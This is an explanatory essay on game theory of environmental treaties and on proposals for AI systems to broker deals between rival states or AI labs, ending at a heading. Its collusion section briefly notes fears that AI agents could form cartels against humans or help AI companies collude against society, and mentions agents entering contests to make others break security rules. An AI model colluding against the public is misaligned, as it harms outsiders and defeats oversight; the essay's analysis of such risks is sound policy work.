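# Could AI brokers make rivals cooperate? What the theory and record of environmental treaties say

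## What is a treaty that nobody can enforce?

An international environmental agreement is a treaty in which governments promise one another to limit some kind of environmental damage, such as acid rain, overfishing or climate change. There is no world government to force a state to join, or to keep its promises once it has joined. Since about 1990, economists have studied when states keep such promises anyway. Their answers are relevant to a newer idea, that AI systems could broker agreements that rival states or companies have failed to reach by themselves.

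### Public goods and free riding

The climate is the standard case. Nearly two hundred countries emit carbon dioxide into the same atmosphere, where it mixes, so a tonne does the same harm wherever it came from. A country that closes its coal plants pays for the replacements itself, but every country benefits from the slightly reduced warming, including those that closed none. Economists call a stable climate a public good, meaning something everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it. Enjoying it without paying a share of the cost is called free riding.

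A small example illustrates the temptation. *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) and other papers use the same standard payoff rule, but the dollar figures here are illustrative. Ten identical countries each emit one unit of pollution. Emitting it saves the polluter $10 billion and does $3 billion of damage in each of the ten countries, including the polluter. If all ten pollute, each saves $10 billion but suffers $30 billion of damage, a net loss of $20 billion. If all ten stop, each neither gains nor loses.

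But a country deciding alone would pay $10 billion to stop polluting and spare itself only $3 billion of damage, while the other $27 billion of benefit would go abroad. It is $7 billion better off polluting, whether or not the other nine stop. A country does best as the only polluter, when it is $7 billion better off than if all ten stopped, and worst as the only one that stops, when it is $27 billion worse off. Every government knows that all ten would gain by stopping together, but each still does better by continuing to pollute.

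The example treats each country as a single decision-maker with one budget. Finus (2008) concedes in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* that almost all of the theory does the same, leaving out elections, lobbies and disagreements between ministries.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

With two players instead of ten, this is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each does better by testifying against the other, whatever the other does, so both testify and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. *Game theory and climate diplomacy* (DeCanio and Fremstad, 2013) replaces the suspects with two great powers that can each abate (cut emissions) or pollute. It compares the dilemma with a coordination game, in which each side wants to do what the other does. The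 table ranks the four possible outcomes for one country, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other country's ranking is the same with the roles swapped.

| Game and own choice | If the other abates | If the other pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: abate | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: pollute | 4 | 2 |
| Coordination game: abate | 4 | 1 |
| Coordination game: pollute | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by polluting, whatever the other does. Both therefore pollute and get their second-worst outcome, although they would have got their second-best if both had abated. Neither can improve its own outcome by changing course alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Talking does not help much, because a country that has promised to abate still gains by breaking the promise.

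The coordination game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the payoffs of 3 and 4 are swapped, so a country now prefers joint abatement to polluting while the other abates. The game has two Nash equilibria, because neither country wants to switch alone if both pollute or if both abate. An agreement to abate would therefore hold without enforcement. But a cautious government that looks only at the worst possible outcome will still pollute, because abating could leave it with 1 while polluting guarantees at least 2. A go-between could solve this problem by assuring each side that the other will abate. The same assurance would not change the outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side prefers to pollute whatever the other does.

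Much therefore depends on which game the countries are in. DeCanio and Fremstad count 144 distinct two-by-two games and find that 25 could describe climate talks, assuming that both sides prefer joint abatement to joint pollution and that each suffers from the other's emissions. In eight of the 25 there is no real conflict, and a deal should come easily. They doubt that the climate is one of those, given how little two decades of negotiation had produced by the time they wrote. They lean towards the coordination game, reasoning that if unchecked warming threatens civilisation, no power wins by being the last to pollute.

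That argument is strongest for the United States or China, because neither can keep emitting as before without endangering everyone, itself included. It is much weaker for a country that produces 1% of the world's emissions. What such a country does barely affects the risk, so it is in the same position as the country with $7 billion to gain.

DeCanio and Fremstad argue that if the countries that want a deal offer to pay others not to defect, each government has a reason to announce that it is about to defect. They also point out that great powers care about their relative strength, so one might reject a treaty that would enrich it but enrich its rival more.

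### Self-enforcing agreements

Inside a country, the government gets people out of such dilemmas by force. It passes a law against dumping waste in the river and fines whoever breaks it. Between countries, treaties depend on consent. States drew up general rules for them in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* in 1969, which came into force in 1980. The convention defines a "party" as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force, and a "third State" as one that is not a party. A signature is often not enough, since many treaties require a state to ratify, which means to confirm its consent formally. Under the convention, a treaty is invalid if a state was coerced into it by force. The convention also affirms the old principle that states must keep the agreements they have made, but this principle doesn't bind a state that never agreed.

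A state can also leave a treaty. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, when membership no longer suited it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the premise that no third party can enforce such an agreement. The agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each party must prefer joining and keeping it to the alternatives.

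Such an agreement can disappoint in three ways that are worth distinguishing. In the example with ten countries, three might join and stop polluting while seven stay out. All ten might join, but seven of them cheat. Or all ten might join and comply, but the treaty requires each to cut its pollution by only 30 per cent. Total pollution falls by three units out of ten in each case, so nobody could tell which had happened by looking only at the atmosphere.

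The remedies are quite different, though. A treaty with too few members has a participation problem, one whose members break their promises has a compliance problem, and one that requires little more than its members would have done anyway lacks depth. A satellite that detected every cheat might rescue the treaty with seven cheats, provided that the others acted on the evidence. It would not help with seven outsiders, who have broken no promise, or where everyone is faithfully delivering 30 per cent.

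Full participation with hardly any depth does occur in practice. Almost every country signed the United Nations climate convention of 1992, and Finus suggests this was because it contained good intentions but no specific obligation to cut emissions.

Economists have mostly studied joining and cheating separately. Finus explains that those who build membership models study who will join and assume that members comply, while those who build compliance models take the members as given and study whether threats can deter cheating. A real treaty must get countries both to join and to comply. Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that Kyoto's emission limits were too generous, but that tightening them would achieve nothing by itself, because a new treaty would have to enforce participation as well as compliance.

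The failures also worsen one another. Tougher terms make membership more burdensome, which gives countries a reason to stay out. When a country stays out, the treaty tends to get weaker for those who remain. Harstad explains in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that members consider the harm they do to each other when setting their cuts but ignore the harm they do to outsiders, so a smaller group chooses smaller cuts. He adds that joining a treaty is much like contributing to a public good, since a member restricts its own economy partly for the benefit of countries that did not join. A treaty meant to prevent free riding therefore faces the same problem when countries decide whether to join.

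A member is an actor that has joined an agreement, and an outsider is one that has not. The members together form a coalition, which economists call stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Leakage is the shift of the restricted activity from members to outsiders. For example, a steelworks may move to a country without limits, or members may burn less oil, which lowers the world price and leads outsiders to burn more. Some treaties have a minimum participation rule, under which the agreement binds no one until a stated number or share of actors has joined, such as eight of ten countries. Transaction costs are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and checking and enforcing a deal, and they exclude the cost of the cuts themselves. The ten countries in the example polluted even though their transaction costs were zero.

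### Where the theory came from

Four works published within about five years founded the field. Karl-Göran Mäler's "The Acid Rain Game" appeared in 1989. Michael Hoel wrote in 1992 about conventions that oblige every country to make the same reduction, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco wrote in 1993 about strategies for protecting the environment internationally, and Barrett's article came out in 1994. Finus and Caparrós reprint all four under the heading "Foundations" in *Game Theory and International Environmental Cooperation*, a collection of 49 articles.

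Much of the theory since then is based on a two-stage game, which Karp and Sakamoto trace to the economics of industrial organisation, the study of how firms compete. Countries first decide whether to join the treaty. Then the members choose the cuts that are best for them jointly, and each outsider does what is best for itself. Similarly, the firm that gains most from a price cartel is often one that stayed out, since it benefits from the high price and can still sell as much as it likes.

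In two early models, Barrett found that a treaty could do little to improve on no cooperation at all when many countries shared the resource. In the first, the number of members, the treaty's terms and the outsiders' behaviour are determined together. In the second, countries interact repeatedly, with no final round, and can renegotiate.

Another school, which began with Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens in 1992, concluded more optimistically that an agreement among all countries can be stable with the right payments between them. Finus objects that this depends on a very strong threat. In one common version, if any group leaves, all the remaining countries stop cooperating too. It is not obvious that they would, since they could still gain by working together. Finus also argues that a theory in which only full cooperation is stable cannot explain why there is so little of it.

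Yet states often sign environmental treaties. The University of Oregon's *International Environmental Agreements (IEA) Database Project*, now at Université Laval in Quebec, lists over 1,100 multilateral agreements, 1,500 bilateral ones and more than 250 others. According to the database's guide, *Definitions*, these totals count amendments as agreements and include treaties that have ended or never came into force. Of the 1,270 multilateral entries that Karp and Sakamoto took from it for the years 1800 to 2018, 512 were amendments and 224 were protocols, which are treaties that add to an earlier one, leaving 534 other agreements. Harstad gives the average membership of an environmental agreement as 25 countries.

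States have been concluding fewer of these treaties for more than a decade, according to a summary in IEADB's *Research notes*, but they continue to adopt decisions under existing ones. *Climate Mainstreaming in Environmental Treaties* (Olivier and Morin, 2025) collects 19,457 regulatory decisions that states adopted between 1945 and 2025 under 379 treaties on subjects other than the climate.

In 2005, Charles Kolstad and Michael Toman coined the term "paradox of international agreements" for the mismatch between the theory and all this treaty-making. Part of the paradox may be only apparent, because a count of treaties doesn't measure their depth. The database deliberately ignores whether a treaty had any effect, so a thousand shallow agreements would be compatible with the pessimistic models. But some treaties have done real good, and Harstad has built a model in which large, effective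 agreements can survive, as have Karp and Sakamoto. Karp and Sakamoto's model requires patient governments that believe success is possible but not easy.

An AI broker, in the broad sense, is any AI system that helps rival parties find, make or keep an agreement. It would be another go-between, presumably faster and better informed than a human diplomat. It might lower transaction costs, catch cheats, or give a nervous government the assurance that the coordination game calls for. The ten countries in the example already had all these benefits. Which of the three failures could such a broker repair: countries that stay out, members that cheat, or terms that require almost nothing?

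## What do people expect AI brokers to do?

The boldest hope is that AI brokers will make bargaining easy enough for people to settle most conflicts over pollution, noise and other harms among themselves. It builds on an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a factory's smoke harms a neighbour. If bargaining were easy, the two could agree on a payment that left both better off, and no regulator would have to decide how much smoke to allow. In practice, somebody has to find everyone the smoke affects, get them to agree on terms and make sure the factory pays, which often costs more than the deal is worth.

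In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents, meaning software that can perceive, reason and act on somebody's behalf, to reduce such transaction costs dramatically. They point out that these costs are often for human labour, which software might replace for very little. Agents could also conduct many negotiations at once and continue them for longer, for example by starting to haggle in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

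### Bargaining over harms

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* takes this idea furthest. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, wrote the 2025 essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone will have a personal AI agent that learns their preferences and bargains for them. If a family has a child with asthma, its agent would ask diesel trucks for a high fee to enter the street. A delivery truck's agent would compare the fee with the cost of a detour, then either pay the residents or take the detour. If a neighbour in labour had to get to hospital, the residents' agents would waive the fee.

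*Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), uses the same example. Nobody today would draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution, so a council either closes the street to vehicles or lets them pollute it for free.

Krier's strongest claim is about large groups. In his example, a factory wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents, whose agents "solve the collective action problem instantly" by forming a coalition and naming a single price. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra smoke would do each resident $100 of harm, or $1 million in all, and earn the factory $600,000. No resident would spend weeks organising the others to avoid a $100 loss, so without agents the factory goes ahead, although the residents lose more than it gains. With agents, the residents ask for $1 million, which is more than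 the factory would earn, so it doesn't increase its emissions. If the extra smoke were worth $1.5 million to the factory, it would pay the $1 million and still profit, and the residents would receive full compensation.

The residents can charge the factory only because in the story they have a right to clean air. Krier calls the starting allocation of rights a constitutional choice, which agents can make explicit but cannot settle. If the factory had a right to pollute instead, the residents would have to raise money to pay it to stop, and each could leave the other 9,999 to contribute. Countries bargaining over the climate are in much the same position, because none can forbid another to emit.

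Deals that require everyone's consent are also vulnerable to holdouts. If a developer needs every homeowner on a street to agree, one of them may demand an absurd sum. Krier suggests that the homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. An owner who exaggerated would risk losing the deal and, he argues, would not be paid more. For owners who still ask too much, he proposes a tax on the price they claim. He would also make any group that blocks a project compensate the people who lose by it. Both measures would require someone with the power to collect the money.

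Krier does not think agents can replace the state. He suggests that automated escrow, in which a neutral system holds the money until the terms are met, could enforce contracts too small to be worth a lawsuit. But if a delivery company agrees to a fee and then refuses to pay, a court must be able to make it pay. He also concedes that nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen, and that some catastrophic risks cannot be priced, so the state has to prohibit them.

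Krier also discusses a problem raised by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Rulers can promise not to abuse their power, but no outside authority can hold them to it. Krier answers that, with public records and automated audits, rulers would lose more by breaking that promise. Every government that signs a treaty is in a similar position.

Krier expects people to use agents first for office thermostats and household chores, and later for disputes about parking and urban planning. He lists disputes between states last, and only as a use for "perhaps one day". His essay is therefore weak support for AI-brokered treaties, which would have to work without the courts he relies on.

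### Representing the parties and finding a deal

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the idea to rival labs and states. Many people fear that these will race, developing more capable AI as fast as possible because a competitor might get there first. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought hopes that automated negotiation will help them find and commit to alternatives they all prefer. Human negotiators often miss the best available deal when time is short, there are many parties or the parties cannot speak openly. An AI system could explore many possible agreements and examine what different coalitions might think of each.

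Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from 2026, describes how this might work. Each party has its own AI delegate, which reads the background documents and asks its principal (the person or organisation it represents) about anything still unclear. The delegate then chooses a negotiating strategy, and consults the principal again if an important question comes up and it cannot confidently predict the principal's answer. The delegates communicate through a neutral AI mediator run by a trusted third party. The mediator hears from each side privately, then looks for terms that all sides would welcome and proposes them. It cannot impose those terms, unlike the mediators in some game-theoretic models, which players can allow to make their moves for them.

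Forethought also sketches a system for groups of 3 to 300 people. It would interview everyone briefly, map where they agree and disagree, and redraft its proposals until they have broad support. Forethought considers this the most achievable of its ideas, partly because an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine did something similar in 2024. Another system would search profiles of what people want and can offer, then introduce potential partners who have never met.

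The sketch most relevant to treaties may be what Forethought calls "charter tech". This software would read a proposed constitution, company charter or treaty, forecast how the parties would behave under it, look for ways to abuse the rules and suggest safer ones. Economists who model treaties already do this by hand for a few simplified clauses. A system that did it well could show drafters that a clause would drive members out, or that no wording would keep everyone in.

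A delegate is useful only if it represents its principal faithfully. Shahidi and colleagues compare a home seller, who mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, with a buyer, who may care about dozens of things, including schools, safety and commuting time. An agent has much more to get wrong when it represents the buyer. A government in arms or climate talks is surely more like the buyer. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that an agent supplied by a shopping platform may steer its user towards whatever benefits the platform. A government would have a similar worry if its delegate ran on a model from a rival country.

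Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes for AI advisers that people trust and that have good grounds to trust one another's reasoning. In his example, if an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, really were dangerous, the advisers would all recommend avoiding it, and humanity could coordinate around their advice. That could be enough in the coordination game, but in the prisoner's dilemma an honest adviser would have to tell its own side that defecting would benefit that side.

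### Carrying secrets between rivals

Two labs may be unable to talk frankly even if both would like to slow down. A lab that admits it could accept a six-month pause shows its competitor how much it would concede, and the competitor keeps that information if the talks fail.

One proposal for solving this problem uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in sealed hardware. The hardware is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer in which a program runs in isolation. Even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read the data inside or change the program without detection. The hardware can also give the labs cryptographic proof of which program is running. The procedure has five steps:

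1. All the labs inspect and approve the program, including the model's instructions.
2. Each lab sends in its true position, encrypted so that only the sealed program can read it. A lab might state how soon it could train a certain model, which precautions it would take if enough others did the same, and how big a lead it could tolerate for a particular rival.
3. The model compares the positions and looks for terms that every lab could accept.
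4. It reports either that a deal is possible, together with the minimum conditions, or that no deal is possible.
5. If there is no deal, the program deletes everything, and no lab learns which of the others blocked it or why.

Cryptographic methods can calculate a joint result from secret inputs without a trusted third party, but somebody must specify the calculation in advance. A language model could handle less precisely defined positions. For example, one lab might accept a pause on large training runs if safety research is exempt, while another defines safety research more narrowly. The model could detect the mismatch and suggest a compromise.

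The proposal is an untested sketch, and it protects secrets less well than it appears to when only two labs take part. If a lab would accept any pause and learns that no deal is possible, it can infer that the other lab would accept none. A lab could also submit false positions to find out what its rival would accept, demanding a pause of twelve months, then six, then three, until the answer changes. Limiting the number of attempts would make this harder.

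Forethought acknowledges a more general problem, which is that impossibility theorems imply parties will sometimes gain by misreporting their position to a mediator, unless the mediator gives up many good deals. At best, Forethought hopes for a design in which parties rarely gain by lying, or find it hard to tell when they would. This is hard to reconcile with Krier's confidence that honesty would be the best policy in his bargaining club.

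ARIA considers secure hardware already practical, but says it offers weaker guarantees than advanced cryptography, which is still impractical for many applications. Forethought judged in 2026 that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation did not yet exist.

Even if the sealed model correctly identifies a possible deal, labs in a prisoner's dilemma would each still gain by breaking it. The proposal leaves compliance to separate measures, such as inspections, reports and sanctions. As a possible extension, the labs could keep sending confidential reports to the sealed model, which would output only whether all of them were still complying. The labs would have to prove that their reports were true.

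### Checking compliance and settling disputes

Some agreements fail because nobody can trust the others to comply, even though every decision-maker would be happy with the terms. Forethought's 2025 paper suggests using AI arms inspectors in such cases. A state might let an AI see secrets it would never show a foreign official, if it could be sure the AI would not leak them.

In the 2026 sketches, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. For labs, one question might be whether either had trained a model above an agreed size. The auditor examines the confidential data, asks for anything that seems missing, and writes a report for both sides that also covers how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. It then deletes its copy of the data. Forethought considers this technically difficult because the useful versions may need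 to be very reliable. An organisation that wanted to cheat could fabricate records, and the more ambitious versions might need robots to visit its offices and interview staff.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) expresses the hope that such tools will help people trust agreements that are currently unenforceable. An auditor's report could reassure parties that want to comply, but a party that gains by cheating needs another reason to stop.

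Forethought proposes that when the parties disagree about whether somebody has broken the deal, they turn to an AI arbitrator they accepted in advance. The arbitrator would gather documents, interview both sides and explain its ruling. Either side could pay a small fee for a deeper review or a larger one to involve human auditors, and could go to court as a last resort. The system might also carry out its own rulings, for instance by releasing money from escrow.

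Forethought concedes that current systems cannot yet handle conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world. It also notes that an arbitrator's rulings are useful only if courts enforce them or the contract enforces itself. States seldom have a court that could enforce a ruling against them, so they would have to put something valuable in escrow before any dispute arose. A government that expected to break its promise would have little reason to agree.

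### Binding the parties

ARIA wants to go beyond monitoring and make promises hard to break. It wants agents to be able to make "credible commitments", verifiably binding themselves to future actions, often using cryptography or secure hardware. An agent might prove that it has erased a lender's copy of someone's financial history, or give up some of its own options in advance. AI agents can also inspect one another's code before dealing with each other, and game theorists have shown that programs able to do this can sustain cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

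The ARIA programme has nearly £50 million. ARIA plans to open the programme's Arena, where agents will run organisations in a small economy, in early 2027. Some agents will enter the Arena's contests solely to make others violate their security rules. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an earlier project, also funded by ARIA, on whether agents that do not trust each other can design, negotiate and follow such agreements on their own.

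However, an agent can bind only what it controls, such as a payment it can lock up or a file it can delete. A government that promised to close its coal plants can still keep them open, and a lab that promised not to start a training run can still start it, unless the software controls the plants or the chips. Forethought's 2025 paper considers giving sufficiently robust AI systems the power to enforce some treaty provisions. It also warns that tools for making commitments could lead to a race to extort others with credible threats, or could fix humanity's choices before people are wise enough to make them.

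### Collusion and congestion

The same tools would help people cooperate against everyone else. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among the dangers, along with AI companies colluding against the rest of society. ARIA worries that agents skilled in cryptography might form cartels against humans. Confidentiality makes the problem worse because outsiders cannot see what the parties have agreed. If the leading labs secretly negotiated a pause, outsiders might struggle to tell whether the labs were being careful or restricting supply to keep prices high.

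Forethought still favours building carefully chosen versions of these tools. It expects others to build them anyway with less thought for the risks, and thinks society could also use them to coordinate against abusers. But it admits it doesn't know which versions would do more good than harm.

Easier negotiation could even create new collective action problems. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When AI lets people tailor an application with very little effort, each applicant has good reason to send more, but employers then receive so many that they find it harder to choose the right candidate, and the job market may work worse than before.

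### Which obstacle would each function remove?

These proposals would do much more to reduce ignorance, bargaining costs and distrust than to reduce the incentive to stay out. A free rider may know exactly what a treaty says and stay out because it trusts the members to comply. Krier's coalition is supposed to overcome this incentive through speed and low cost alone. Binding promises might also overcome it, if members promised cuts that took effect only once enough others had joined. The table shows what each function is meant to achieve.

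| Function | What the AI broker would do | Obstacle it is meant to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Finding deals | Search for partners and terms, and form coalitions | Bargaining cost and missing information; for Krier, also the incentive to stay out |
| Carrying private information | Compare secret positions and reveal only whether they allow a deal | Missing information, because frankness is risky |
| Representing a party | Learn what a party wants and negotiate for it | Bargaining cost |
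| Checking compliance | Inspect confidential records and report breaches | Lack of trust |
| Settling disputes | Judge quickly and cheaply whether somebody broke the deal | Lack of trust and the cost of enforcement |
| Binding the parties | Make a promise hard to break, or dependent on what others do | Lack of trust; possibly the incentive to stay out, if the promise depends on others joining |

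## Why do stable treaties tend to be small or shallow?

The standard model of treaty membership assumes that governments already have most of what an AI broker could offer them. They bargain without difficulty, know one another's costs and benefits, and keep every promise. Their only decision is whether to join, and most still stay out.

### The basic model

Suppose that n identical countries can each either cut their pollution or carry on as before. A cut costs the country that makes it c and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of b. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) and *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) both analyse versions of this model. A collective action problem exists only if c is between b and nb. If c were less than b, each country would cut its pollution on its own. If c were more than nb,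 a cut would cost more than the whole world gained from it.

In the two-stage game described earlier, countries first decide whether to join the treaty, then whether to cut pollution. Outsiders always pollute, because a cut would cost them c and bring them a benefit of only b. Members do what is best for them as a group. When k countries have joined, one member's cut is worth kb to the group, so members cut only if kb ≥ c. If k is too small to meet this condition, the treaty requires no cuts.

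If kb ≥ c, each member gains kb − c compared with a world in which nobody cuts, and each outsider gains kb. If kb < c, everyone gains zero. For a treaty with k members, the two parts of stability become exact conditions:

- **Internal stability (nobody leaves):** a member's gain when there are k members must be at least as large as an outsider's gain when there are k − 1.
- **External stability (nobody joins):** an outsider's gain when there are k members must be larger than a member's gain when there are k + 1. Equal gains are not enough, because the model assumes that an indifferent country joins.

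Only a treaty whose membership is the smallest whole number at or above c/b meets both conditions. It has just enough members to make cutting worthwhile. If one left, the others would stop cutting, and the leaver would lose the benefit of all their cuts. The threat is believable because the remaining members would be better off polluting. In a larger treaty, the others would keep cutting, so the leaver would save c and lose only b.

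In the earlier example with ten countries, a cut cost the country making it $10 billion and was worth $3 billion to each country. Ten divided by three is 3.33, so four countries join. Compared with all ten polluting, each of the four gains $2 billion and each of the six outsiders gains $12 billion.

With 100 countries, b = 1 and c = 2.5, three countries join. Each pays 2.5 and benefits from three cuts, so it gains 0.5, while each of the 97 outsiders gains 3. The world gains 292.5. If all 100 countries had cut, it would have gained 9,750, so the treaty achieves 3% of the possible gain. A fourth country's cut would be worth 100 to the world, but that country would pay 2.5 and get back only 1.

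If c = 59.5, sixty countries join. Each member again gains 0.5, and each of the 40 outsiders gains 60. The total gain is 2,430, or 60% of the possible 4,050.

Barrett points out that although the decision to pollute is a prisoner's dilemma, the decision to join is a game of chicken. Every country would like to stay out, but if too few others have joined, it does better to join than to let the treaty collapse. The model doesn't determine which countries join, so if three of 100 do, they could be any of 161,700 possible trios.

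### Large treaties with little to gain

The table shows how the outcome changes with the cost of a cut, again for 100 countries and b = 1.

| Cost of a cut | Members | Possible gain if all cut | Gain under the treaty | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 9,750 | 292.5 | 3% |
| 19.5 | 20 | 8,050 | 1,610 | 20% |
| 59.5 | 60 | 4,050 | 2,430 | 60% |
| 99.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

As cuts become more expensive, it takes more members to make them worthwhile, so the treaty grows. But each country also gains less from cooperating. When a cut costs 99.5, all 100 countries join and each gains 0.5. Barrett gives a similar example with 150 countries and a cost of 149, where everyone cooperates and each country gains 1. He concludes that states can sustain worldwide cooperation only when they don't really need it.

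Karp and Simon note that making pollution control cheaper can backfire in this model. If an invention reduced the cost of a cut from 59.5 to 2.5, the possible gain would more than double, but 57 of the 60 members would leave and the actual gain would fall from 2,430 to 292.5. The problem disappears only if the cost falls below 1, because each country then cuts without a treaty. Barrett thinks industrial countries were in this position with ozone-depleting chemicals, which each would have wanted to ban even if no other country did.

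The paradox concerns the share of the possible gain that a treaty achieves. In absolute terms, the treaty does the most good when a cut costs about half of what it is worth to the world. The paradox also does not always hold. Karp and Sakamoto examine another common payoff rule, in which a treaty's size and the value of cooperation sometimes rise together and sometimes move in opposite directions. They consider it unwarranted to claim that cooperation is generally lowest where it would be most valuable.

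### Barrett's two models of 1994

In the linear model, a country cuts everything or nothing. The first of Barrett's 1994 models uses richer cost and benefit functions, so countries can choose how much to cut. The members move first, anticipating how outsiders will respond. If each further cut is worth less than the last, outsiders respond to the members' cuts by cutting less themselves.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published an account of this approach soon after the 1992 Rio environmental summit. In its example, each of ten countries benefits equally from every unit of pollution removed, but each unit a country removes costs it more than the last. A country acting alone would remove 40 units, while under full cooperation it would remove 400. The table gives the resulting net benefits.

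| Members | Each member | Each outsider | All ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A treaty of three is stable because a member that left would get 4,600 as an outsider to a treaty of two, no more than it gets by staying. A treaty of four is not stable, because a member gets 5,600 but could get 6,200 by leaving. When a country leaves, the remaining members cut less, which punishes it, but not enough to keep a fourth country in.

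The stable treaty captures 12% of the possible gain. That share falls quickly as the number of countries rises: with 100 countries, according to a formula in Karp and Simon's paper, the treaty still has three members but captures only 0.12%. Other cost and benefit functions in the FAO's account support treaties of two countries, or no treaty. One set of functions can support a treaty of any size, up to full participation, but when there are many countries, a large treaty forms only if it would achieve little more than the countries would achieve separately.

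In Barrett's other model, governments deal with each other year after year, which should help cooperation because countries can punish a cheat later. They could all agree to cooperate until someone cheats and then to stop cooperating for ever. In the FAO's example, this "grim" strategy deters cheating among any number of countries, provided that they value next period's benefits at least half as much as this period's.

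But nobody would want to carry out the threat, because once a country had cheated, every country, including those it had wronged, would do better to forgive it and start again. Barrett therefore requires punishments to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the countries that must punish a cheat would not collectively prefer to forgive it.

His 1998 paper shows how this works in the linear model. A country that has cheated for one round must make amends by cutting alone for one round while the others pollute. Take 100 countries again, with b = 1 and c = 2.5. During the punishment, each of the other 99 gains 1 from the cheater's cut. If they forgave the cheater immediately and all resumed cutting, each would gain 97.5, so they forgive, and the cheater knows in advance that they will. With only three countries, the other two would each gain 1 by punishing and 0.5 by forgiving, so they punish.

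In general, full cooperation survives only if b ≥ nb − c, so n can be at most c/b + 1. That allows three countries when c = 2.5 and sixty when c = 59.5, as in the model without repetition. The FAO also reports limits for a repeated game in which further cuts bring diminishing benefits. As an index of the gains from cooperation fell from 0.49 to 0.28 and then 0.21, the maximum number of countries rose from 67 to 88 and then 102. These are only upper limits for full cooperation, and the repeated model does not predict what happens with more countries.

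### Other costs

Part of the disagreement about these results arises because, with the cost functions Barrett used, a large group of members might choose cuts so deep that their emissions became negative. Sartzetakis and Diamantoudi (2002), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the model algebraically and found that stable treaties have only two, three or four members whenever there are at least five countries. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* gives a maximum of three if emissions must stay above zero. Santiago Rubio and Alistair Ulph replied in 2006 by letting emissions fall to zero but no further, which made large treaties possible again for some costs and benefits.

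Karp and Simon explain more generally when a large treaty can hold. A country that joins loses by raising its own cuts to the level of the existing members, but gains because the enlarged group then decides to cut a little more. It joins only if the gain outweighs the loss. In the linear model, 59 members cut nothing and 60 cut everything, so the existing members respond strongly when the sixtieth joins. When costs rise smoothly, they respond only slightly.

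Earlier models assume that the cost of cutting one more unit of pollution rises at a steady or increasing rate as a country cuts more. Karp and Simon prove that if the benefit of each unit cut is constant, this assumption limits a stable treaty to three members. They also argue that the assumption is unjustified, because real countries switch between technologies. Without it, a treaty of any size can be stable, even when there is much to gain from cooperation.

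This example illustrates their model with invented numbers. A hundred countries burn coal and emit one unit each, and every unit removed is worth 1 to each country. Solar power removes a country's whole unit at a cost of 30.45. If solar is the only alternative to coal, 31 countries join the treaty. Gas plants then become available, which remove half a country's unit at a cost of 0.9. With 59 members, the countries in the treaty would choose gas and remove 29.5 units in total, but with 60 they would choose solar and remove 60. No member of the larger treaty wants to leave, because the others would then switch to gas, so 60 is a stable size. The treaty captures 60% of a possible gain of 6,955.

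But if solar cost 30.60, a member would gain 29.4 by staying and 29.5 by leaving. The treaty of sixty would no longer be stable, and the only stable treaty would have two members, both using gas. The invention of gas plants could therefore almost double the membership or reduce it to two, depending on a difference of half a per cent in the price of solar. Even at the lower price, a treaty of two is also stable, and countries could get stuck in it although nearly all of them would prefer the larger one. Karp and Simon refute the claim that large, valuable treaties are impossible in this kind of model, but they don't show that such treaties are likely.

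### Unequal countries and payments

Real countries are not identical. The FAO observes that this makes it easier to see how a treaty could get started, since the countries with the most to gain would join first. Hoel (1992) and Barrett (1997) found that these differences don't necessarily make the treaty more effective. Payments between countries seem more promising, but they do little good if the countries are alike.

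The three members who each pay 2.5 for a cut could also pay a fourth country to join. Its cut would be worth 3 to them and would leave it 1.5 worse off, so a payment between those amounts would make everyone better off. The four members would then gain 6 in total. But each could get 3 by leaving while the others continued to cut, so keeping all four in would take 12, and they would have only 6 to divide.

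If three countries were irrevocably committed, they could pay all the others to cut, since each further cut would cost them 1.5 and bring them 3. Yet each of the three would rather leave the other two to pay, so the same free-riding problem arises among them.

Payments work better when some countries care much more about the damage than others. A country that values a cut in pollution at more than its full cost will pay a neighbour to make it, even if no one else contributes. The ozone problem seems similar on Barrett's view, because industrial countries had enough reason of their own to ban the chemicals, and one remaining task was to make a ban attractive to poorer countries. Climate change is harder to address this way because so few countries would gain from paying alone.

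### Asking for less

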